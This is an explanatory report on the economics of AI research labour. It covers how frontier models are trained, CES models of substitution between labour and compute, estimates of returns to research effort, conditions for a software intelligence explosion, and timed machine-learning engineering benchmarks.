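# Returns to research labour in frontier AI development: how benchmark tasks relate to actual model training

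## What research labour does in building a large language model, and how its returns are defined

Research labour is the thinking, coding and judging that go into improving AI models. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, once got it only by hiring people. They now also get it from AI agents, which are language models that write code, launch experiments and act on the results. The returns to research labour are the extra progress that extra labour brings. Cheap agents could speed up AI progress a great deal if it is held back by a shortage of labour, but much less if the shortage is of computing power.

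A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which number more than a trillion in the largest models, until the predictions are good. Frontier companies publish little about how they do this. The fullest accounts come from developers who release their models openly, but a company with a far larger budget may well work differently.

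### From raw text to a finished model

The work starts with data. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek assembled more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents for its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Computers do the bulk processing, such as removing duplicates, but people decide how much of each kind of data to keep and what to throw away. DeepSeek, for example, filtered out templated and auto-generated pages.

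Those decisions are hard to make by reasoning alone. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, points out that scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like excellent training material. So researchers run small experiments, called ablations, in which they change one thing about a small model, train it, and compare it with an unchanged copy. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. This took eight Nvidia H100 chips about a day and a half, or roughly 290 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of use of one AI chip). The team ran more than a hundred ablations. Its members had to choose which changes to test, keep each comparison fair and interpret noisy scores, while the chips did the training.

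Choosing a data mixture is the most mechanical example of the procedure. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes one method, RegMix. Researchers draw many candidate mixtures at random and train a small proxy model on each. They fit a regression that predicts a model's score from the proportions in its mixture, apply it to a large pool of simulated mixtures, and use the one with the best predicted score for the large training run.

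All of this assumes that a mixture that does well in a small model will also do well in a large one. Researchers can check this over a limited range. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fitted a law on models of up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one of 55 billion. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes how mathematics and code are harder to extrapolate, because tiny proxy models train too little to give accurate answers about them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's account of its open models, reports a partial remedy. The small models scored no better than chance on some tests, so the team instead measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which starts to change much earlier. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that researchers can safely drop a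 change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps one needs a longer trial before anyone relies on it.

The main training run comes next. The Allen Institute's team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then used it to train one of 32 billion. Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from the bulk of the text, took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 H100 chips, and for much of that time the researchers were just monitoring the run.

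Monitoring a training run can turn into research at short notice. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The team traced the spikes to extreme values in the layers that route each token to a few of the network's many specialised sub-networks. It remedied them by capping those values and, whenever a spike appeared, using slightly older parameters to choose the route. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why these remedies work. Hugging Face had to restart its main run after a trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem, despite all its ablations.

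Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions, reasons and uses tools. For post-training, researchers collect example answers, write the tests or scoring rubrics that define a good attempt, and set up reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The Allen Institute's post-training took about nine days and involved many repeated runs because, as Ettinger and colleagues explain, the theory is too weak to predict the right settings.

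Researchers evaluate models at every stage, because a team learns nothing from an experiment if it cannot tell which model is better. To build their test suite, the Olmo researchers collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 outside models, grouped tests that produced similar model rankings, and dropped tests that were too noisy to guide a decision.

Every stage also depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads training over thousands of chips, recovers from crashes and keeps the hardware busy. Work on this software is the clearest case of labour substituting for computing power. Improvements to algorithms and infrastructure made the Olmo team's reinforcement learning four times as fast, which had much the same effect on that part of the work as having four times as many chips.

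For SmolLM3, ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. At companies with bigger research programmes, the final run takes the smaller share of computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The margins of error are wide, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations, but most of the money went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

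### Labour, compute and the idea-production equation

Research compute is the computing power a company spends on experiments, as distinct from the final training run and from serving users. Human labour is work people do alone, agentic labour is work agents do alone, and hybrid labour is the work of people directing agents. Much of the work at OpenAI is now hybrid. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Purely agentic work is growing too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures in which the share of the company's research and development work that agents completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

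Research labour and research compute are easy to confuse when AI agents do the research, because both use chips. A company can use the same chip to run an experiment or to run an agent that plans experiments. In economic terms, the first use counts as research compute and the second as labour.

The output elasticity of labour is the percentage rise in research output when labour rises by 1% and compute stays the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures output as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By its figures, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such gains, which come from better methods rather than more computing power, are called software progress.

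Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect efficiency to labour and compute with an equation that most of this literature uses in some form:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. K is research compute and L is research labour. F combines K and L into a single quantity, research input. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

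The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ equals 1, a steady research input raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as A grows, because the easy ideas have gone. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects the losses from working in parallel, since people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, a term Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use in *Estimating Idea Production*.

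For F, Whitfill and Wu choose a form with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

F(K, L) = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute and 1−γ the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits F. When σ is exactly 1, the formula above is undefined, and F becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

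Suppose the weights are equal, compute and labour both start at 1, and a company then quadruples its labour while keeping compute fixed. If compute and labour are perfect substitutes, F is their average, (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. If σ = 1, F is the square root of 4, which is 2. If σ = 0.5, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6.

| Case | Research input with 4 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
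|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2.5 | 50.5 | none |
| σ = 1 | 2 | 10 | none |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |

Most importantly, research input has a ceiling when σ = 0.5. As labour grows, the labour term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the fraction approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Adding agents therefore cannot raise research input above 2 unless the company also adds compute.

The three cases start out alike, though. When compute and labour are equal, a 1% rise in labour raises F by about 0.5% whatever the value of σ, so the output elasticity of labour is 0.5 times λ in every row. The rows diverge only after labour has grown a lot relative to compute. A company that measured the effect of a small increase in labour would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of a hundredfold increase.

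There is also a dispute about what K should be. As frontier models grow, a test at nearly full scale needs more computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run fewer such tests. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version that replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company has enough compute to run. That number is research compute divided by training compute, times a factor x for extrapolation. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, x is 1,000. The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about whether labour and compute are substitutes, and how well extrapolation works in practice bears directly on which version is closer to the truth.

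### Returns to research effort

The elasticities so far describe a single moment. To estimate how much a sustained increase in effort raises software efficiency, forecasters use the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that r is 1 if efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles, and 2 if it quadruples.

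When φ is below 1, r equals λ/(1−φ). Dividing the idea-production equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · F^λ / A^(1−φ). Doubling F multiplies the numerator by 2^λ. Growth then stays faster than before until A^(1−φ) has risen by the same factor, by which point A has doubled λ/(1−φ) times. With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, r is 1.5.

If agents take over all the research, r = 1 becomes a threshold, because better software then means more or better agents, which supply more research labour and improve the software further. Chan and colleagues describe how progress then depends on r. Below 1, diminishing returns outweigh this feedback and progress fades; at 1, progress keeps its pace; above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

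That reasoning assumes that research input can keep growing with the supply of agents. If σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, research input cannot keep growing, because F has a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that efficiency would then take off only if φ were above 1, meaning that discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed human staff would set off an explosion. They find that fairly implausible, which seems right. We can therefore conclude very little from a high r without also knowing σ.

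### Faster researchers, and faster companies

Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress less than doubling their speed does. Suppose λ = 0.4, about the harshest penalty mentioned in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, an Alignment Forum essay. A company that doubles both its researchers and its chips doubles F, but its progress speeds up by a factor of only 2^0.4, or 1.32. If the numbers instead stay the same and everyone and everything, chips included, runs at twice the speed, the company does two years of work in one. This holds for any λ, because there are no additional researchers to get in each other's way.

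In practice, only the researchers would speed up. A 47-day training run would still take 47 days if they thought twice as fast, so the gain would be less than double. An AI agent that finishes a day's work in ten minutes adds speed, while a thousand copies of it add numbers and incur the penalty for working in parallel. A count of agent-hours doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of numbers.

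People similarly confuse two measures of how much AI helps. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise what a researcher gets done. Research speed-up is the factor by which a company's overall rate of AI progress rises, after accounting for all bottlenecks. The same uplift can give different speed-ups, depending on σ and λ. An uplift of 4 acts like four times the labour. With perfect substitution and λ = 1, it gives a speed-up of 2.5. With σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, research input rises by a factor of 1.6, and the speed-up is the square root of that, about 1.26.

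Uplift shrinks in a similar way inside a single job. If agents make coding ten times as fast and coding fills half of a researcher's week, the same work still takes 55% of the old time, an uplift of 1.8. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, generalises this with a model based on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements, so slow progress on one holds back all the others. OpenAI reports faster coding and more experiments per researcher in its own work, but cautions that overall progress probably will not keep up with those figures.

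People outside a company cannot observe σ, λ or r, so two questions remain: whether benchmark tasks resemble the work of training a frontier model, and what data would allow precise estimates of the elasticities. A benchmark can give people and agents the same problem and the same chips, a comparison that ordinary company records seldom allow. But a problem that fits into a few hours may leave out the loss spike that appears weeks into a run, or the choice of a training recipe that nobody can test at full scale beforehand. Two of the largest gaps in the data, according to Cunningham and colleagues, are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies and how the companies divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running agents.

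## Estimates from company spending and headcount

Outsiders can get some indication of σ from what AI companies buy. Over the past decade, chips have become far cheaper per calculation, while researchers have not become cheaper. If companies responded by spending a growing share of their research budgets on chips, chips can probably do some of researchers' work. A shrinking share would suggest the opposite. Whitfill and Wu used a regression based on this idea to produce the first estimate of σ for frontier AI companies.

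### From prices to σ

Suppose a company wants a given amount of research input, F, at the lowest cost. It pays a wage w for each unit of labour L and a price p for each unit of research compute K. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much to F as the last dollar spent on labour, because otherwise the company could save money by moving a dollar from one to the other. For the CES function this means:

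[γ/(1−γ)] · (K/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of the line relating the log of compute per worker to the log of the wage measured in units of compute. Suppose chips halve in price and wages don't change. With σ = 2, compute per worker quadruples, and spending on compute doubles relative to the wage bill. With σ = 0.5, compute per worker rises by only 41%, too little to offset the lower price, so spending on compute falls relative to the wage bill. With σ = 1, the ratio of compute spending to the wage bill stays the same whatever the prices.

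The other version of the model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If T is the compute used for training, one such experiment costs p · T/x, which goes up whenever models grow faster than chips get cheaper. The same steps then lead to:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + a constant

The only change is the extra term for training compute, but it reverses the result.

### Two answers from 27 data points

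Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 company-years, 11 of them from DeepMind. They assumed that all research labour before 2025 was human. They also gave each company its own intercept, so the regression mainly compares each company with itself over time. The table shows their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

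| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

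Labour and compute look like strong substitutes when the estimate uses raw compute, but like perfect complements when it uses near-frontier experiments. In the second case, the estimated σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the model does not allow negative values.

Both results come from the same history. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more computing that its share of spending rose, as expected if computing can substitute for labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The share of spending on these experiments still rose, which suggests that companies couldn't easily replace them with more labour.

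Whitfill and Wu say their checks leave the picture qualitatively unchanged, which is true for the experiments version but not quite for raw compute. For raw compute, their alternative calculation of compute prices gives 0.89, which is below 1 and so indicates complements, and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out 1.

### How far to trust the inputs

The weakest input is research compute. The news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's spending on research compute was a third of its spending on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that 1:3 ratio to every company in every year. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the share of about a tenth for final training runs, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since a company can count a large experiment as training.

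When Whitfill and Wu posted a draft online, a reader pointed out that their method put OpenAI's research compute at around $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. They replied that this kind of error doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it doesn't vary with relative prices. They are right, because multiplying K by the same number every year changes only the intercept. But the estimates of σ are too low if the true share of compute used for experiments rose as chips got cheaper, and too high if it fell. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it rose or fell.

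The fixed ratio is a bigger problem in the experiments version. If K is always a third of T, then K/T never changes, so the number of near-frontier experiments is the same in every year of the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. As a result, T appears on both sides of the equation, and the only thing left to explain is how headcount moved with prices and model size.

The same problem undercuts their main argument for preferring the experiments version. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope. When they added it, the slope fell from 2.58 to about zero. But research compute in this dataset is training compute divided by three, so the regression uses part of the outcome variable as an explanatory variable. The slope could easily have fallen this way even if raw compute were the right input.

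The labour figures have problems too. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from sales or operations staff. If companies hired proportionally more non-research staff once they had products to sell, compute per researcher rose faster than the data show, and the estimate of σ is too low. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. Researchers' shares in their companies have since become very valuable, so pay probably rose faster than the data show, which would make the estimate of σ too high. The sizes of these opposing errors are unknown.

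Even perfect data would not rule out endogeneity, where a third factor moves both sides of an equation. For instance, better research tools could raise wages by making researchers more valuable, and also let each researcher use more chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to address this by using local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, keeping only the variation in relative prices that local wages could predict. This barely changed the estimates. In the experiments version, however, the instrument's F-statistic is 9.9, just below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 10 for a strong instrument.

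Readers of the draft also doubted that AI companies minimise costs in the way the derivation requires. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by a factor of 1.5 and doubling its chips by 1.18, even though the company spent more on chips. On those guesses, the ratio of labour's contribution to compute's was about nine times the ratio of labour spending to compute spending. Spending might not follow usefulness because rapid hiring strains managers, and because a company can get chips through investment deals instead of at market prices, or buy them to serve customers or keep for later. Whitfill and Wu accepted the general point and suggested controlling for the previous year's headcount. They also had better spending figures, from OpenAI, which paid about $700 million in salaries and $1 billion for research compute in 2024. Using these figures cuts the mismatch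 from a factor of nine to between three and four.

They also accepted the objection that the model treats all labour as alike. Companies have mostly been able to hire more researchers, but hardly ever researchers who think ten times as fast. AI may supply such researchers, and ten years of hiring data cannot show how well speed or brilliance substitutes for chips.

A year later Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the results inconclusive. That seems right, because the regression shows how much depends on whether experiments have to grow with the models, but not whether they do.

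### When software progress would run away

σ matters so much because of what happens if AI can do everything a researcher does. Suppose each AI researcher needs c units of compute to run, and a company has a fixed amount, K_inf, for running them. Labour is then H + A · K_inf/c, where H is the human staff, so it grows in step with efficiency, A. Substituting this into the idea-production equation shows whether progress accelerates without limit while the stock of chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case, which the table also restates in terms of r, the returns to research effort.

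| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway progress | In terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | no r is high enough while φ is below 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | r > 1/(1−γ) |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |

When σ is above 1, AI labour alone can eventually sustain research, and the weight on compute no longer matters. When σ is 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, 1−γ, so runaway progress requires higher returns. The estimate of 2.58 therefore makes runaway progress possible if returns are high enough, while the estimate of −0.10 nearly rules it out.

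When σ = 1, the outcome depends on the weights given to labour and compute. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, so the threshold is r > 1.82. The weights can also be based on spending, because Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research input with respect to it. OpenAI's spending of $700 million on labour and $1 billion on compute would give a labour weight of 0.41 and a threshold of 2.43. The reader's guesses about Anthropic imply a labour weight of about 0.71 and a threshold of 1.4. Greenblatt's labour weight lies between these two.

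### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Whitfill and Wu wanted to inform a debate between Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch as arguing that if labour and compute are complements, an acceleration driven by software can last only until compute runs short. Epoch added that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other. The main evidence in the debate at the time came from manufacturing plants, which may have little in common with AI research.

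Davidson's essay calculates the ceiling using the parameter ρ, which equals (σ−1)/σ. With ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. The ceiling equals the weight on compute raised to the power 1/ρ.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with compute at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 54 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 7.4 |
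| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |

The conditions for runaway progress describe what happens in the limit, but this table shows that progress could speed up greatly even if those conditions are not met. With σ at 0.83, progress cannot run away, but it could still become thirty times as fast, which would be momentous. With σ at 0.5, its speed could at most double. No existing dataset is sufficient to distinguish between these values.

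The best argument for Davidson's side is historical. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of researchers by three or four orders. Companies are still spending a rising share of their budgets on compute. If compute and researchers were strong complements, companies with so many chips per person should by now be gaining almost nothing from more chips, and the share they spend on them should be falling. Davidson took this as a reason to think that ρ is no lower than −0.2 when raw compute is the input.

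Someone who believes in bottlenecks can reply that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, rather than raw compute. They can argue that this number has hardly grown, because the models have grown as well, so companies have to buy more chips each year to run the same number of experiments. Davidson answers in the essay that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so if near-frontier experiments were the constraint, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade, and it did not. But that comparison is for the whole world, and a single company may have kept up its number of experiments by raising its budget. A company that spends half its training budget on experiments a thousandth the size of its main model can run 500 of them, whether the main model costs $1 million or $100 million.

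A thought experiment also counts against a low ceiling on the gains from research labour. A company with OpenAI's chips, but with staff who think ten times as slowly, would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of faster thinking to stop at human speed. One objection is that the slow company would have chips to spare, while real researchers constantly ask for more, so real companies are already closer to the limit. That is a fair objection, but it supports only the claim that compute matters now, and leaves open how much more progress additional labour could bring.

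The most important objection to the conditions themselves comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, which argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If efficiency multiplies research compute as well as labour, both inputs to F grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever σ is, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ), and the growth rate of A rises without limit whenever φ + λ is above 1, even with σ close to zero. Whitfill and Wu agreed when readers raised this point, but noted that it does not apply directly to the experiments version, because each efficiency gain goes into a more ambitious frontier model, which again takes a lot of compute to experiment on. A company could avoid this by holding its models at a fixed capability for a while and reducing the compute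 they need. Whether efficiency gains for experiments would keep pace with those for running AI researchers is an open question, because experiments are mostly training and AI labour is mostly inference, the running of finished models.

Chan, Davidson and their colleagues now describe the evidence on compute as mixed, because it is unclear how well small experiments will predict what works at ever larger scales.

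### Estimates of the returns to research effort

If σ is 1 or more, the outcome depends on r. Researchers usually estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency in a field with the growth of labour in that field.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
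| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compiles these figures, and Ho and Whitfill's come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which holds compute constant in its simulations, uses 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Taken at face value, the estimate for language models exceeds both the threshold of 1 and the threshold of 1.82 that follows from Greenblatt's weights. The estimate for computer vision exceeds only the threshold of 1, and the estimate for chess exceeds neither. The ranges are too wide for any of these comparisons to be secure.

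Chan and colleagues show what such values would mean if nothing else slowed progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's results over three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If AI did all the research and the first doubling of efficiency took 4.5 months, each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The λ estimate is odd, however, because λ should not exceed 1. If λ were lowered to 1 and r stayed the same, progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 23 months to reach that speed, so the timing depends on λ as well as r.

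Chan and colleagues are frank about the weaknesses of these estimates. Their most serious worry is that compute grew very quickly in the years that the data cover, so some of what looks like a return to labour may be a return to chips. The size of the error is easy to work out for σ = 1. In steady growth, with g for the growth rate of each quantity:

(1−φ) · g_A = λ · [(1−γ) · g_L + γ · g_K]

Dividing efficiency growth by labour growth alone gives r multiplied by (1−γ) + γ · g_K/g_L, where γ is the weight on compute and g_K and g_L are the growth rates of compute and labour. If γ is 0.45 and compute grew twice as fast as labour, the multiplier is 1.45, so a measured 1.89 corresponds to a true r of 1.30, which is below the threshold of 1.82.

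Improvements that depend on scale cause a related problem. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large savings when training uses a lot of compute and much smaller savings when it uses little, so part of its measured benefit came from the growth in compute over the same period. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers might find fewer such improvements, and r would then be lower than in the past.

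Labour is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the distinct people who had published in a field. This leaves out engineers who never publish and people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. A broader definition would include many people who contributed nothing. Only the growth rate of labour matters for r, so a miscount does not affect the estimate if it stays proportional to the true number. Chan and colleagues point out that a miscount that is not proportional could bias the estimate in either direction.

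Estimates of r could be too low because of what they omit. Most cover only pretraining and ignore progress in post-training and in the software that lets models use tools. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could. All these models come from economies where research grew by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested them at the rates an AI workforce might reach.

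Cunningham and colleagues use a different measure of research effort, which addresses part of the compute problem. They average the growth in researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. Staff and chips both roughly tripled each year, and so did algorithmic efficiency on the estimate they use, so the return is about 1. This result is also fragile, because other estimates of efficiency growth that they list run up to a factor of ten a year, which would make the return 2.1.

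Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In their data, the index rises about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. With a return of 1, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. The true figure was probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high and because a gain in people's output overstates the gain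 in total research effort. But it is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The conditions for σ treat AI labour as a perfect replacement for human labour. Weak-link models drop that assumption and divide work into complementary tasks, so output can never be much greater than the slowest task allows, however fast the others become.

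Karthik Tadepalli applies this to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour. Runaway progress needs both to improve fast enough, which means the return for each must be above 1.

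The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research staff, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and who does them. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how task lengths are distributed in METR's test suite, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return for capability is 3.45 after removing the part of the trend that came from more compute and allowing for how strongly the tasks complement each other.

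Both central values are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He says this figure is not a probability of runaway progress. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws.

The high figure for capability is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that work inside AI companies has the same mix of short and long tasks as 96 tasks from a benchmark. If companies have more very long tasks than the benchmark, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of their work, about 30% at the low end of Tadepalli's range. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it covers whether AI can take over from human researchers but not whether the two together would run short of chips.

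Weak links can exist inside the training process too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls as the other process comes to account for nearly all the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, further work can at most double its speed. AI could therefore produce a burst of efficiency gains that ends well before any runaway acceleration.

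*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a weak-links model to the whole American economy, including its production of new ideas. In the model, automation and new ideas each increase the other, so growth speeds up, but slowly. A draft from March 2026 has two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links have gone. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November.

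The same mechanism applies to AI companies, but these dates don't, because agents may take over tasks there much faster than machines took over work in the wider economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The large gains arrive only after the vast majority of such tasks have been automated.

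## Timed benchmarks of machine-learning engineering

Timed benchmarks allow a more controlled comparison than company accounts do. Their designers choose a machine-learning problem with a numerical result, such as a model's accuracy or a program's speed. They give the problem to both skilled people and AI agents, with the same fixed hours and chips. The people's scores or times are the human baseline.

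METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven tasks in language-model pretraining and coding. Each task gives the person or agent a baseline solution to improve, and the score compares the result with a reference solution. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, a total of 568 hours of skilled work. Few other benchmarks have such human data, because it is expensive to collect.

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with published results on 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. In one task, the agent has to predict the ratings in SICK, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for how closely the two sentences are related in meaning. The agent gets a description of the task, the data and 24 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, but no starting code. In that time it has to choose a method, write the code, train a model and save predictions for pairs whose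 ratings it has not seen. A scoring program then calculates the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the human ratings, which is 1 if both rank the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The published result to beat is 0.854, from 2024.

Each agent in this test consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that prompts the model at each step. One scaffold has the model draft several solutions, debug those that crash and improve those that run, producing a tree of alternative programs. Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks and fell short on the other 16. But the models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

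The published results are also a poor baseline for measuring labour, because nobody recorded how many hours went into reaching 0.854 or how many failed ideas came first. An agent that matches that result in a day has done something useful, but we can't say how many days of a researcher's work that replaces.

MLE-bench has the same limitation. It gives agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Entrants in those competitions put in very different amounts of time. PaperBench has agents reproduce the work in 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and grades them against 8,316 rubric items. The agent has to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, but the idea comes from the paper.

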